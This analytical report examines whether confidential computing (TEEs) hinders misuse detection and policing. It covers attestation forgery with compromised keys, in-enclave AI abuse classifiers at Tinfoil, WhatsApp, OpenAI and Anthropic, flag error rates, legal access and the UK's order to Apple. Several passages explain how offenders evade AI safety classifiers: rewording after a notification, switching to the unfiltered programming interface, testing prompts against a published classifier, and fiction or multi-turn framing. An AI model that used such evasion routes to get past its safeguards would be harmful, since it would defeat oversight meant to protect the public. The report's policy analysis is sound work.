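Any organisation, including a criminal one, can issue TEE Anchor certificates, so users still have to decide whose certificates to accept. Sakurai also assumes that attackers cannot reach the operator's machines. The proposal therefore protects against impostors but not against the operator or its staff.

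### Trust placed back in the cloud company

Customers who rent from a large cloud company often have to trust it for another reason. *SoK* found that all the major providers it reviewed control critical parts of the software that protects the confidential machine, and that some also intervene in attestation. A customer may therefore depend on the cloud company's own service to check whether the company can access the machine.

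According to the survey, this directly contradicts the providers' claims to offer confidential computing. It matters in practice because Germany's health-technology body, gematik, requires TEEs for electronic patient records and wants the infrastructure provider to be technically unable to access the keys.

A provider that supplies part of the protected software could in principle use that control against misuse, by making its part refuse unapproved programs or by changing it in response to a court order. The survey did not test either possibility. A careful criminal would look for a service that let them supply and check as much of the software as possible themselves.

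### Who could exploit a false proof

Suppose a bank will release its customer list only to the statistics program with measurement 3a91. A fraudster runs an altered version, with measurement f418, on his own server, and it copies the whole list to him. He has a signing key from a compromised processor, so he can send the bank a validly signed report containing 3a91. The bank's key service finds the measurement it expects and releases the key to the list.

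If the bank also requires a certificate from a cloud company it trusts, the fraudster's processor won't have one, and he gets nothing. But the extra check would not stop him if he ran that cloud company or had access to its server room.

A dishonest owner has the time and physical access the attacks require. A regulator should therefore give little weight to an attestation from a machine that only its owner guards. Hess and colleagues recommend locked enclosures, numbered seals, outside inspectors and switches that cut the power if someone opens the server. These measures would make the evidence much stronger, but they cover only the machines the owner declares.

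A criminal who rents a machine in a large cloud is in a weaker position because he has no physical access to the server. He also has little reason to forge a report, since the host has no list of approved software. The flaws instead help the host, which has physical access and controls the surrounding software. Working with the police, the host could try to extract keys from a suspect's machine. It might also be able to send a false report to the suspect's key service and receive the keys to his encrypted data.

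This could restore some of what police would have lost if Sky ECC's servers had used encrypted memory. It would require specialised work on one server at a time, so it would lower $r$ in the earlier formula (the share of inspection that the technology removes) for important targets but hardly at all for routine scanning. It would also depend on the hardware, since the software attack works on Milan chips and the suspect might choose a newer one.

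Hospitals and banks are exposed to the same attacks. KU Leuven (2025) warns that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could use Battering RAM, another physical attack on Intel and AMD servers, without leaving a trace. Better memory encryption would protect hospitals and banks, but it would also prevent the police from using these attacks. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

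## Automated abuse checks inside the protected environment

A company that runs its own AI service in a TEE can check for abuse without letting its staff read any conversations. The software inside the TEE includes a classifier, a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. This in-enclave safeguard reads each conversation and can block a reply, send the company a short signal that contains none of the text, or both. Attestation can cover the classifier along with the rest of the software, subject to gaps like those Trail of Bits found at WhatsApp.

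Such safeguards suit published services. In an open rental, a criminal tenant would simply leave the classifier out.

### What needs a human reader

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how an AI company monitors conversations it can read for abuse. Classifiers check for specific violations during the chat. If one flags a suspected request for spam or malware, the system can steer the model's reply with extra instructions or, in a few cases, stop the model from replying.

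Other checks cover more than a single conversation. Software summarizes individual exchanges and searches the summaries for activity that looks harmful only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. Staff investigate accounts with repeated violations. Analysts also compare unusual bursts of activity with outside reports and monitor hacker forums. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, likewise combines automated detection with human review on its ordinary services, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*.

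A classifier is easy to run inside a TEE because it needs only the current conversation. Summarizing a whole account is harder because the TEE would have to keep or fetch earlier conversations, which some private services deliberately don't store. Human review is impossible unless the user agrees to show someone the text. Losing human review matters a great deal because reviewers catch the classifier's mistakes.

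### Tinfoil's one-bit flag

Tinfoil's consumer product, Tinfoil Chat, has a simple safeguard of this kind. In a post of 14 September 2026, Tinfoil said that it evaluates AI models before hosting them and runs separate safeguard models inside enclaves.

The safeguard models check the AI's replies against part of Tinfoil's acceptable use policy. When a reply breaks one of those rules, the enclave releases a one-bit violation flag and the conversation's ID number. The text and the category of the violation stay inside. According to Tinfoil's *Privacy Policy*, the company attaches the flag to the user's account to notify the user, and repeated violations can lead to suspension or a ban.

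Suppose the safeguard flags one of a customer's conversations. Tinfoil already has the account and billing records, the internet address, the time, the name of the AI model and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that went in and out. From the flag, it learns only that the conversation broke a rule, so it doesn't know whether the AI explained how to make a bomb or wrote a scene for a thriller.

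The design has some consequences for misuse:

- The safeguard judges replies. If the AI refuses a request, there may be nothing to flag, so Tinfoil may never learn that somebody tried. A user who types out a plan for an attack and asks only for better grammar could also get a harmless-looking reply.
- Notifying the user is fair to someone who has done nothing wrong, but it also tells an offender which conversation gave him away. He can reword the request or open another account.
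- The safeguard covers only Tinfoil Chat. Tinfoil does not apply it to the programming interface or to rented containers.

The third point probably matters most, because an offender who can write a few lines of code can avoid the safeguard altogether by using the programming interface. Tinfoil has a commercial reason for leaving this gap, since businesses that build products on the interface may not want a supplier judging their customers' conversations. But the safeguard currently deters mainly people who use the chat product and don't know or care that they could use the interface instead.

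### What other services release

WhatsApp's version releases less. On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to its AI inside the Private Processing system. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, analyse what happens to moderation when "cannot read" also means "cannot moderate". In their account the AI model itself refuses some requests, because its training taught it to, and separate classifiers in the TEE can trigger a refusal as well. The user receives an encrypted refusal. Meta's ordinary systems never receive the prompt, the classifier's judgement or the refusal. (For the classifiers, Christakis and Swire cite an older Meta page about its Llama 3 models, so the current set may differ.)

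They add that the service temporarily blocks users who repeatedly try to get round its safety measures. But they also say the system wipes its memory after each request and starts each session afresh. It is hard to see how a block could outlast the session unless the record is kept on the user's phone, which an offender would control.

Meta would also struggle to act on a flag if it had one. Requests reach it through a relay run by another company, Fastly, so Meta's gateway handles the encrypted request without learning who sent it. Human reviewers see a conversation only if the user reports it. Reporting works reasonably well between two people, because the victim of a threat can report the sender, but in a chat with an AI the offender is the only person who could report the conversation.

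OpenAI's design is for business customers and releases more information. Some of these customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or replies after processing a request. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect misuse without ending that arrangement. The company says it needs some context over time to recognise a risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* explains that the system therefore looks for patterns across related interactions. The records stay on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them encrypted under keys that the customer controls.

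When the system flags possible abuse, the customer gets the full alert and may share the content with OpenAI. OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity unless the customer shares more. CDO Magazine reported that OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the customer, but that its staff don't get the content even then.

OpenAI's use of confidential computing is newer. On 25 November 2026 it announced that a small group of customers was testing Private Inference, which isolates their data while the model runs. According to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Private Inference and the safety system together make up one product for businesses.

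Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at first required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention. In September 2026 it announced EFS, a scheme that stores the data in the customer's cloud account under the customer's own keys. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), automated monitoring sends its findings straight to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to look at them.

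| Service | What the automated check examines | What the company learns | What the user or customer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil Chat | The AI's replies, against part of the use policy | One flag and a conversation ID, tied to an account | That the safeguard flagged the conversation |
| Tinfoil's programming interface and containers | Nothing | Nothing about content | Nothing |
| WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, as Christakis and Swire describe it | Prompts and replies | Nothing about content or refusals | That the AI refused |
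| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Patterns across related interactions | Category and severity | The full alert |
| Anthropic's EFS | Customer data in the customer's own cloud account | No content through staff review | The findings |

An alert to the customer is useful when the customer is honest. A bank whose employee is using its account to write fraudulent emails will want to know, and it can read the conversation and dismiss the employee. If the customer is a fraud gang, the alert goes to the gang, just as warnings from Google's memory scanner go to whoever rented the machine. OpenAI's separate signal partly covers this case because OpenAI also learns the category and severity.

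Apple and Google have published designs that would at least make such a signal visible. A filter on Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers would have to be in the software images Apple publishes. In Google's Encrypted Zone, a count of abuse flags would presumably have to be on the enforcer's list of permitted statistics.

A company may have a legal reason to prefer the WhatsApp approach, a reason Christakis and Swire call "no knowledge, no liability". Recent lawsuits against AI companies depend on what the company knew, or should have known, about dangerous conversations. More careful monitoring creates more evidence for future plaintiffs. A classifier that refuses requests without reporting them prevents some harm and leaves the company with no record of having known about them. Plaintiffs could still argue that the company should have known enough to act, and Christakis and Swire expect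 attention to shift to how companies set the classifiers' thresholds.

### One million conversations

A flag without content is hard to act on because violations are rare. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 break its rules. Its classifier catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else. (These are invented figures.)

It catches 95 of the 100 violations. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 innocent conversations, or about 5,000. The service therefore gets about 5,095 flags, of which 95 are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are violations, $s$ the share of violations that the classifier catches and $f$ the share of innocent conversations that it flags, the chance that a flag is right is

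$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{95}{5{,}095} \approx 1.9\%$$

An ordinary company could read the flagged conversations and find most of the 95 real cases. At five minutes each, this would take one person about 425 hours, or 11 weeks. A company that receives only flags has 5,095 identical records and can't tell which cases are real. It could ban everyone flagged, in which case about 53 of every 54 bans would be mistakes, or ignore the flags, in which case the safeguard's only effect would be whatever it had blocked.

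A better classifier helps, but for half its flags to be right at the same 95% detection rate, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent conversation in 10,500, instead of one in 200.

A cheaper way to reduce false alarms is to have a second program check what the first one flags. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a two-stage method for sensitive subjects such as biology. A small, fast classifier picks out anything that might be relevant, and a slower model then reasons about each item. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. Both stages could run inside a TEE. If the second stage kept 90% of the real violations and cleared 98% of the false alarms, about 86 real cases and 100 false ones would remain, making nearly half the flags correct.

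That is probably too optimistic, because the two programs would tend to make the same mistakes. A realistic scene about a poisoning could easily fool both. Christakis and Swire list other requests that classifiers miss with or without a TEE: ambiguous questions, new tricks for getting round the rules, harmful aims presented as fiction, and requests built up over many messages.

### What counting flags gains

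Tinfoil reserves suspension and bans for repeated violations. This helps, because an innocent person is less likely to collect several flags than one. If a user has $n$ innocent conversations and the classifier makes its mistakes independently, the chance of at least $k$ flags is

$$P(\text{at least } k) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j} f^{\,j} (1-f)^{n-j}$$

At the same 0.5% error rate, an innocent user with 200 conversations has a 63% chance of at least one flag ($1 - 0.995^{200}$) but only an 8% chance of three or more. The table compares this user with two others who also have 200 conversations, one who broke the rules once and one who broke them ten times.

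| Flags needed before the company acts | Innocent user | One violation | Ten violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 8% | 25% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 2% | Over 99.9% |

Suppose the million conversations came from 5,000 users with 200 each, and ten of those users committed all 100 violations, ten each. If the company acts against a user only after five flags, it catches all ten offenders and wrongly punishes about 18 people, compared with about 3,200 if it acts after one flag.

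But if the 100 violations came from 100 different people, the same rule would catch about two of them. A threshold works against a fraudster who needs new letters every day, but it is close to useless against someone who asks one dangerous question. In terrorism or weapons cases, that single conversation may be the important one.

The calculation also makes the threshold look more reliable than it is, because false alarms are concentrated among certain users. A crime novelist, a nurse who asks about overdoses and a security researcher will set off the classifier far more often than the average user. If it wrongly flags 5% of the novelist's conversations, she can expect ten flags in 200 conversations and has a 97% chance of getting at least five. Most of the people a repeat rule wrongly punishes will have an unusual but lawful interest in crime, drugs or weapons.

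Flags also need to expire. At an error rate of 0.5%, an innocent user gets a false flag every 200 conversations on average, so if flags never expire, anyone who uses the service long enough will reach any threshold.

More detailed signals would let the company treat different offences differently. If each flag included a category and a severity, as in OpenAI's system, staff could act on one flag for weapons but wait for five for insults. However, more detailed signals also reveal more about customers. For example, staff who see a false flag for self-harm could infer something about a customer's health that may not be true.

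An innocent user who wants to appeal has to give up some privacy. Tinfoil can't decrypt saved chats because the keys are on the customer's devices, but the customer could show the flagged conversation to a reviewer. The novelist could clear her name that way if she still had the chat and didn't mind a stranger reading her draft. Someone who had discussed an illness or a divorce might rather accept the ban than do so. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, argues that confidential computing can support strong safeguards without routine human access, but names appeals among the problems still open.

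### Widening the filter

A one-bit flag limits how much information leaves the enclave, but not what that information is about. A service could use the same bit to report that a conversation contains instructions for a bomb or that it mentions a trade union.

Changing what an automated abuse check looks for may take very little work. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* recommends using its safeguard models to classify content against a written policy provided by the user. An operator of such a classifier can extend the filter from terrorism to unauthorised protests by adding a paragraph to the policy, without retraining the model. A government could order the operator to do this, and from outside the enclave the new flags would look exactly like the old ones.

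Defenders of these systems reply that the public would see the change. Tinfoil points out that an altered enclave would either fail the user's check or appear in the public log. Miller (2026) adds in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the logs preserve attestations and code changes, so an auditor can later work out what ran on a given day. An ordinary AI company can widen its filters without leaving such a record.

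This is a real advantage, but it has limits. The measurement must cover the written policy, or the operator could change the policy as freely as someone at Meta could once have changed WhatsApp's unmeasured settings. If the operator retrains the classifier, the log will record that the weights changed but not what the new weights flag. Somebody also has to check the log, and a public record doesn't stop an operator or a government that is willing to widen the filter openly.

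Outsiders can test some of this without reading code. Miller describes a campaign by the security researcher HD Moore, who planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and waited to see whether anyone used them. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many AI providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which runs only TEE-based private inference. The disconnection doesn't by itself show that a TEE leaked. Researchers could test a filter such as Tinfoil's in a similar way, because Tinfoil notifies users of flags. They could open accounts, chat about trade unions or protests, and see whether any notices arrived. A filter built to spy on people would presumably not send the notices, so this test works best on a filter that its operator has widened accidentally or openly.

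Publishing the classifier lets users check what it flags, but it also lets a fraudster run it at home and reword his requests until they pass. Some security experts cautioned that the way OpenAI released its safeguard models in 2025 could create new vulnerabilities and give companies a false sense of security, Fortune (2025) reported. An operator who keeps the classifier secret, as Meta does with its AI models, makes evasion harder, but users then have to trust the operator about what the classifier flags.

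### Whether filters and privacy are compatible

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, doubts that TEEs resolve the conflict between AI features and private messaging. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, write that AI features in messaging apps blur the promise of end-to-end encryption. They are less concerned about features that run entirely on the phone than about those that send the text to a company's server. EFF also says that AI features must not make encrypted conversations less secure, and that users must have an accessible way to turn AI access off.

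The objection is stronger when the server also checks for abuse. Suppose Alice sends Bob an encrypted message and Bob asks an AI service to summarise it. A safeguard in the TEE might then check Alice's words, although she never chose the service and may not know that Bob uses it. This could soon be common, because Meta has announced Side Chat, a feature that will bring its AI into existing WhatsApp conversations. A safeguard that only refused requests would do Alice little harm, but one that flagged accounts would bring a form of monitoring into conversations that had none.

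*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a blog post that introduces an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, says more bluntly that confidential cloud computing rests on "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and that anyone who wants AI in a chat should run it on their own equipment. This would improve privacy but remove the operator's safeguard, because the owner of a device can switch off or replace whatever runs on it. The loss is modest for models small enough to fit on a phone, because offenders can already run those at home.

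Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, calls the choice between privacy and verifiable controls "perhaps a false dichotomy". The essay, written for a fellowship on AI governance, argues that nobody needs to collect or read users' chats if every request to an AI model has to pass through access controls, safety filters and audit logging that outsiders can verify. It adds that AI companies are already building verifiable private services because customers want them, and that an auditor's check is very similar to the one a user's app makes when it connects. Regulators could therefore add requirements about misuse to existing systems instead of forcing companies to build new ones.

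Gloria Z acknowledges that the largest AI models don't fit in a single TEE, and that companies have to let outsiders audit their software without giving away trade secrets. The biggest problem, according to the essay, is probably that the hardware is hard to audit.

The argument is strongest for safeguards that block replies. With the error rates used above, a blocking filter would disrupt about 5,000 innocent conversations in a million. This is annoying, but each mistake blocks only one reply, and nobody outside the TEE learns anything. Flags are a harder case because only they let a company remove a persistent offender, but their errors lead to bans that no one can review without the user's help.

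Gloria Z's proposal also depends on every model running with a filter. Today an offender can leave Tinfoil's chat for its unfiltered programming interface, or rent a machine and load an open-weight model with no filter. To close those routes, the hosts of powerful AI chips would have to refuse any model that ran without an approved filter. Whoever approved the filters would then have the same gatekeeping power as an approver of tenants' software. A filter that nobody could avoid would stop more offenders than Tinfoil's does, but if a government widened its scope, the change would affect everyone at once.

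## What providers, courts and police can still see and do

Unlike automated filtering, the providers' second answer to the concern about misuse does not involve judging what customers write. Even if the content is hidden, the customer's identity need not be, and the host can still end the service. How much this helps depends on what a court can obtain from the host and whether the host ever has a reason to act.

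### One warrant, item by item

In a hypothetical case, victims of a bank fraud report a fake login page, and police trace it to a company that rents out confidential machines and runs a private AI chat service, roughly as Tinfoil does. A judge signs a warrant for everything the company holds on customer 4471, who has used both services.

Tinfoil says it can disclose account, billing, usage, security, support and deployment records when the law requires it. For customer 4471, that means an email address, a sign-up date, some support messages and a list of the machines he started. He may have given a false name, but payment details are harder to fake because a card leads to a bank that has checked its customer's identity. A stolen card or a cryptocurrency payment makes him harder, and sometimes impossible, to trace.

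Other companies may hold the internet addresses too. At Tinfoil, an outside firm called Clerk collects and manages the address logs, and infrastructure companies such as Cloudflare and AWS also see network metadata. If customer 4471 always used a VPN, the addresses lead only to the VPN company, which may have kept no records. If he logged in from his flat even once without the VPN, that address would be enough to trace him.

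Traffic records show when the machine sent data, how much and to which addresses, and police can compare them with events outside. Say the gang sent its fake messages in $k$ separate bursts, and an unrelated machine happens to be busy in any given hour with probability $p$. Among $M$ customers, the expected number of innocent ones who match every burst is

$$E = M \times p^k$$

With 20,000 customers and $p = 0.1$, matching three bursts leaves about 20 innocent customers on average, and matching six leaves 0.02. Six bursts therefore point fairly clearly to one customer, without anyone reading the customer's data. The formula overstates the method's accuracy, because shops that send newsletters every Tuesday morning will match one another far more often than chance predicts. The method also requires an event outside the machine to compare with the customer's activity. If customer 4471 only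 kept a list of victims on the machine, there are no bursts to match.

The company can copy the machine's disk, but the copy is encrypted and the key is in customer 4471's own key service. His saved chats are also encrypted. Tinfoil says a court could compel it to produce the backups, but that the keys are on customers' devices. There may not be even an encrypted copy of the AI conversations themselves, because Tinfoil's inference enclaves never write prompts or replies to disk. A temporary cache in the enclave's memory typically clears within minutes if nobody reuses it. If he let the AI search the web, his queries went to an outside search company, but without his account number or internet address.

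Live memory mattered most in the Sky ECC case, but under confidential computing a copy of it is unreadable unless somebody breaks the hardware protection. Police should still want the machine left on, because while it runs it holds the disk key and the readable data. If the host switches it off, both are lost from memory and only the encrypted disk remains.

The suspect's own laptop and phone are probably more useful to investigators than everything else on the list. The laptop may hold the login for the rented machine, and a tenant's administrator can usually read everything inside that machine. The phone may show the saved chats. British law lets the authorities demand a key or password, and a suspect who refuses faces up to two years in prison, or five in cases of national security or child indecency. American courts disagree about whether a suspect has to reveal a passcode.

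So the account, payment and address records mainly help police identify and locate the customer. Police need to reach him before he learns of the request. Tinfoil says it will try to notify users before a compelled disclosure, unless the law forbids it or notice would be futile, and that it will challenge requests it considers unlawful or too broad. A lawful customer would want that, but investigators in this case would need an order forbidding notice, or customer 4471 could wipe the laptop.

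### Closing the account

A host can stop a machine without reading its memory, but it needs a reason to stop that particular machine. The reason can come from a victim's complaint, a police request, a failed payment or, if the service has an abuse filter, a flag from that filter.

A host can act on a fake login page because outsiders can see and report it. Once a bank sends a screenshot and the address, an employee opens the page in a browser, and the host can cut the machine off the same morning. No outsider sees a list of stolen card numbers on the same machine, so the host receives no complaint to act on.

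If a host closed accounts on suspicion, it would mostly affect hospitals and banks, because renting a confidential machine is ordinary behaviour. In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act also requires a host that ends a customer's service over illegal content or a breach of its terms to state its reasons, including the facts it relied on. A host that could not see what the customer was doing would have few facts to give.

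A host that deletes the machine as soon as the complaint arrives protects the next victim but destroys the machine's memory. It could instead pause the machine, or block its network traffic and leave it running, until police have looked for the keys. The suspect would notice any of these steps, so police who want to seize his laptop while it is unlocked may ask the host to do nothing for a day or two, while the fraud continues.

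### Checking who the customer is

A suspended offender can come back under another name unless the host verifies its customers' identities. Most hosts ask for an email address and a means of payment, while banks have to check much more.

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American companies renting out computing infrastructure should verify the identity of foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to similar "know your customer" rules in other industries and named fraud and help for terrorism among the risks. Providers would have had to collect at least a name, an address and the means and source of payment, according to Ankura's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI*. Their foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks, which matters because offenders often lease servers through a chain of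 intermediaries.

Industry was unenthusiastic. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had not presented clear evidence of why it needed this measure or how it would work, and that the rule could reduce foreign customers' trust in American clouds. i2Coalition, in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), asked for clearer guidance on an exemption for providers that run their own anti-abuse programmes.

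The proposal has stalled. The policy database AGORA still listed the US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as not enacted in May 2026. The US government has since turned to export controls, which require narrower identity checks. A January 2026 rule requires exporters of certain AI chips to identify their customers' remote users in particular countries (Mayer Brown, 2026). A second rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, should stop foreign companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting the chips remotely, according to BIS (2026).

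According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The rule is aimed at Chinese companies that need hundreds of chips, and it gives hosts no reason to ask an individual customer for a passport.

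A general identity check would probably help more with confidential machines than with ordinary ones, because the host's records of who rented a machine and when become the main evidence once the content is out of reach. But a gang can borrow an accomplice's identity, set up a company or rent from a provider in a country without the rule. The 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers of American providers, so an American member of a gang could have opened the account. A journalist's source, who may have good reasons to stay anonymous, would have more trouble than a gang finding someone to open an account for them.

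### Immunity for a host that cannot look

In the EU, the Digital Services Act mostly determines whether a host has legal reason to worry about being unable to see what its customers are doing. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for customers' illegal material or activity on its service if it has no "actual knowledge" of it and acts quickly to remove it or block access after learning of it. In a claim for damages, a host can also lose this protection if it knew facts that made the illegality apparent. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor.

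A host that can't see into its machines should therefore keep its immunity fairly easily. Recital 20 in the Act's preamble supports this. It denies immunity to a provider that deliberately works with customers to break the law, but adds that offering encrypted transmission, or a system that makes users impossible to identify, does not by itself count as facilitating crime. The recital doesn't mention encrypted memory, but the same reasoning seems to apply. A host that advertised its machines as a refuge from the police would have a much weaker claim to immunity.

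A host can still learn about illegal content from others. The bank's screenshot gives it actual knowledge of the fake login page, so it must act. On ordinary web hosting it might delete just that page, but on a confidential machine it can only block traffic or stop the whole machine, including any lawful work the tenant does there. If someone anonymously emails the host to say that the machine also holds stolen card numbers, the host can't check. A notice that doesn't let a careful provider recognise the illegality doesn't create actual knowledge under the Act, so the host doesn't have to act on the email.

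Ignorance is less of a defence under data protection law. Singh, Cobbe and colleagues explain in *Enclaves in the Clouds* that under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation a cloud provider keeps its duties towards encrypted personal data even if it can't read the data or doesn't know that they are personal. But they also find that TEEs benefit providers, who can point to the TEE as evidence that a leak of a tenant's data was not their fault. Their analysis concerns data protection, not criminal tenants, but providers have a similar commercial incentive under both laws, because a host that sees less can be held responsible for less. Christakis and Swire noticed the same incentive among AI companies.

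It is less clear whether Article 6 protects a company like Tinfoil when its own AI writes the offending text. The article protects a host that stores what its customers provide, and a customer provides the request but not the reply.

The EU's e-evidence regulation, which applies from 18 August 2026, speeds up access to the data a host does have. A judge or prosecutor in one member state can directly order a provider in another to hand over data, normally within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. They can request identity details for any offence. Orders for content and most traffic data need a judge's approval and, as a rule, must concern an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. According to the regulation's preamble, providers must hand over the data whether or not they are encrypted, but the regulation does not oblige anyone to decrypt them.

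In the invented case, a Spanish court could get customer 4471's records and his encrypted disk from an Irish host within days, but it could not read the disk. The regulation covers only data that the provider has stored when the order arrives, which excludes AI conversations that the enclave no longer holds.

Besides commissioning experts on lawful access, the European Commission plans to support new decryption capacity at Europol from 2030. That should help with disks whose encryption depends on a password that a person chose, but it will do little against a random key that a chip generated.

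### The British order to Apple

Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Britain's Home Secretary can go beyond requesting data a company holds and order it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. This order is called a technical capability notice. The best-known use concerns Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an option that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud data on the user's devices, so Apple can't read the data even when it receives a lawful request.

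Apple withdrew the option in Britain in February 2025 after receiving a notice, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). Apple also brought a claim to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases. The government asked the tribunal to keep the claim's existence secret, and the tribunal refused in April 2025.

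The judgment of 19 November 2026 by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) recounts what followed. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after a change of circumstances, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals have a separate claim.

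In their November ruling, the judges stated that the government had given Apple a notice, and held that the government had not shown that confirming this would damage national security. They remarked that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

The ruling did not decide whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The notice's contents remain secret. On 21 November, users outside Britain could still turn on Advanced Data Protection, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), by the anoni.net community.

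Because the notice is secret, the two sides can describe it differently. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, says the government ordered Apple to break encryption for British users. The government says the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it has had for years. Both descriptions could be true, since Apple could read everyone's backups before it offered the option.

### Could such an order reach a TEE?

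Under the Act, a notice can require a company to remove electronic protection that the company, or somebody acting for it, has applied. That seems to fit published services such as Tinfoil's and Apple's, because those companies choose the software on their AI servers and apply the protection themselves. An open rental is harder to fit, because the tenant chooses the software and encrypts the disk. The host's hardware encrypts the memory, though, so a lawyer could argue either way about that part. The Home Secretary must also consider whether a demand is technically feasible, and a judicial commissioner must approve it.

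If the power does apply, an operator could comply in several ways, none of which recovers conversations that have already gone.

- It could release server software that copies a named user's requests to the outside. Like a widened abuse filter, it would fail users' checks unless the company also entered it in the public log.
- It could alter the software on the user's side so that it accepts an unlisted server. Tinfoil says that a coerced release of its connection software would also show up in a public log. A company that controls both ends, as Apple does, could change both, though researchers would have a chance to examine the phone's update.
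- It could withdraw the protection from a whole country, as Apple did with its iCloud option. This needs no secret code, and it's the only one of these responses with a known precedent.

The host has fewer options with an open rental. The tenant's key service would reject an altered image, as the clinic's did, so the host would have to either attack the chip or tamper with the parts of the protected software that the host supplies.

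Public logs are hard to reconcile with secret orders. The Act forbids a company that receives a notice from revealing it without permission. American legislators told the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US Attorney General and the Vice President but not Congress. An AI company under the same restriction might publish an unusual release and be barred from explaining it to researchers who asked. The log would make the change hard to hide from anyone, including the people it was meant to catch.

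### Whether the state should have a way in

The British government argues that a judge can authorise police to enter a criminal's home, open a parcel or search a car, and that "the online world is no different", as its spokesperson told Martin. On this view, elected governments and judges should make these decisions, not technology companies. The Sky ECC operation is good evidence of what police could lose, since they learned far more from reading the messages than from tapping the traffic. If nobody could change a protected service on a judge's order, police would rely on seized phones and on flaws in chips, and keeping those flaws secret would leave hospitals exposed to them too. Criminals would not necessarily leave a service because they knew police had this power. Technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that the details of any access scheme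 would probably become public and that criminals would not simply switch services.

The security case against building a way in is that anyone who gets hold of it can use it. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the lawful-interception functions in Vodafone Greece's network to tap about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. A TEE service would be at least as exposed, because its security guarantee depends on nobody being able to make the approved software leak data. A hospital that finds an unexpected new release can't tell whether a British judge ordered it or a thief stole the signing key. Other governments would want the same power, including some without independent courts. Gabbard had a "grave concern" about the British order because it could reach beyond Britain. The most careful offenders would move to their own software and keys, leaving the weakened service to law-abiding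 users who need protection from thieves.

Much depends on how many serious offenders would keep using a service after a log revealed a forced change to its software. The phone networks' customers mostly trusted what the seller told them, which gives some support to the GCHQ officials' argument. The argument is weaker for an offender who rents a bare machine and sets his own rules for releasing keys, because the host has little software of its own to change.

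### Cocoon and the owners without names

Every order so far has gone to a company with an address. The Cocoon network runs confidential AI on machines that belong to other people, and anyone with a suitable server can join and earn cryptocurrency. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, launched it around 1 December 2025, according to ForkLog's *Telegram Launches Decentralized AI Network on TON* (2025).

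According to COCOON's architecture page, a request passes through three parts. The client, usually an app's own server, sends the request and pays for it. A proxy picks a machine, called a worker, based on its models, workload and reputation. The worker runs the AI model and returns the answer. Proxies and workers run in Intel TEEs, and each side checks the other's attestation when they connect. A contract on the TON blockchain lists the approved software, models and proxies.

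According to COCOON's setup guide, a worker's owner needs an Intel processor with the right protection, an Nvidia H100 or newer, a wallet address, some keys and an access token for the site that supplies the models. The required settings don't include a name.

Telegram began using the network to summarize long posts with its first update of 2026, according to its *AI Summaries, New Design and More* (2026). By December, the network also ran Telegram's translations into more than 100 languages and an optional cloud service that turns speech into text, according to Pupík's *Blockchain Life 2026* (2026). Telegram had not disclosed the network's size at launch, according to AlternativeTo's *Telegram launches Cocoon, a decentralized confidential AI network on TON Blockchain* (2025).

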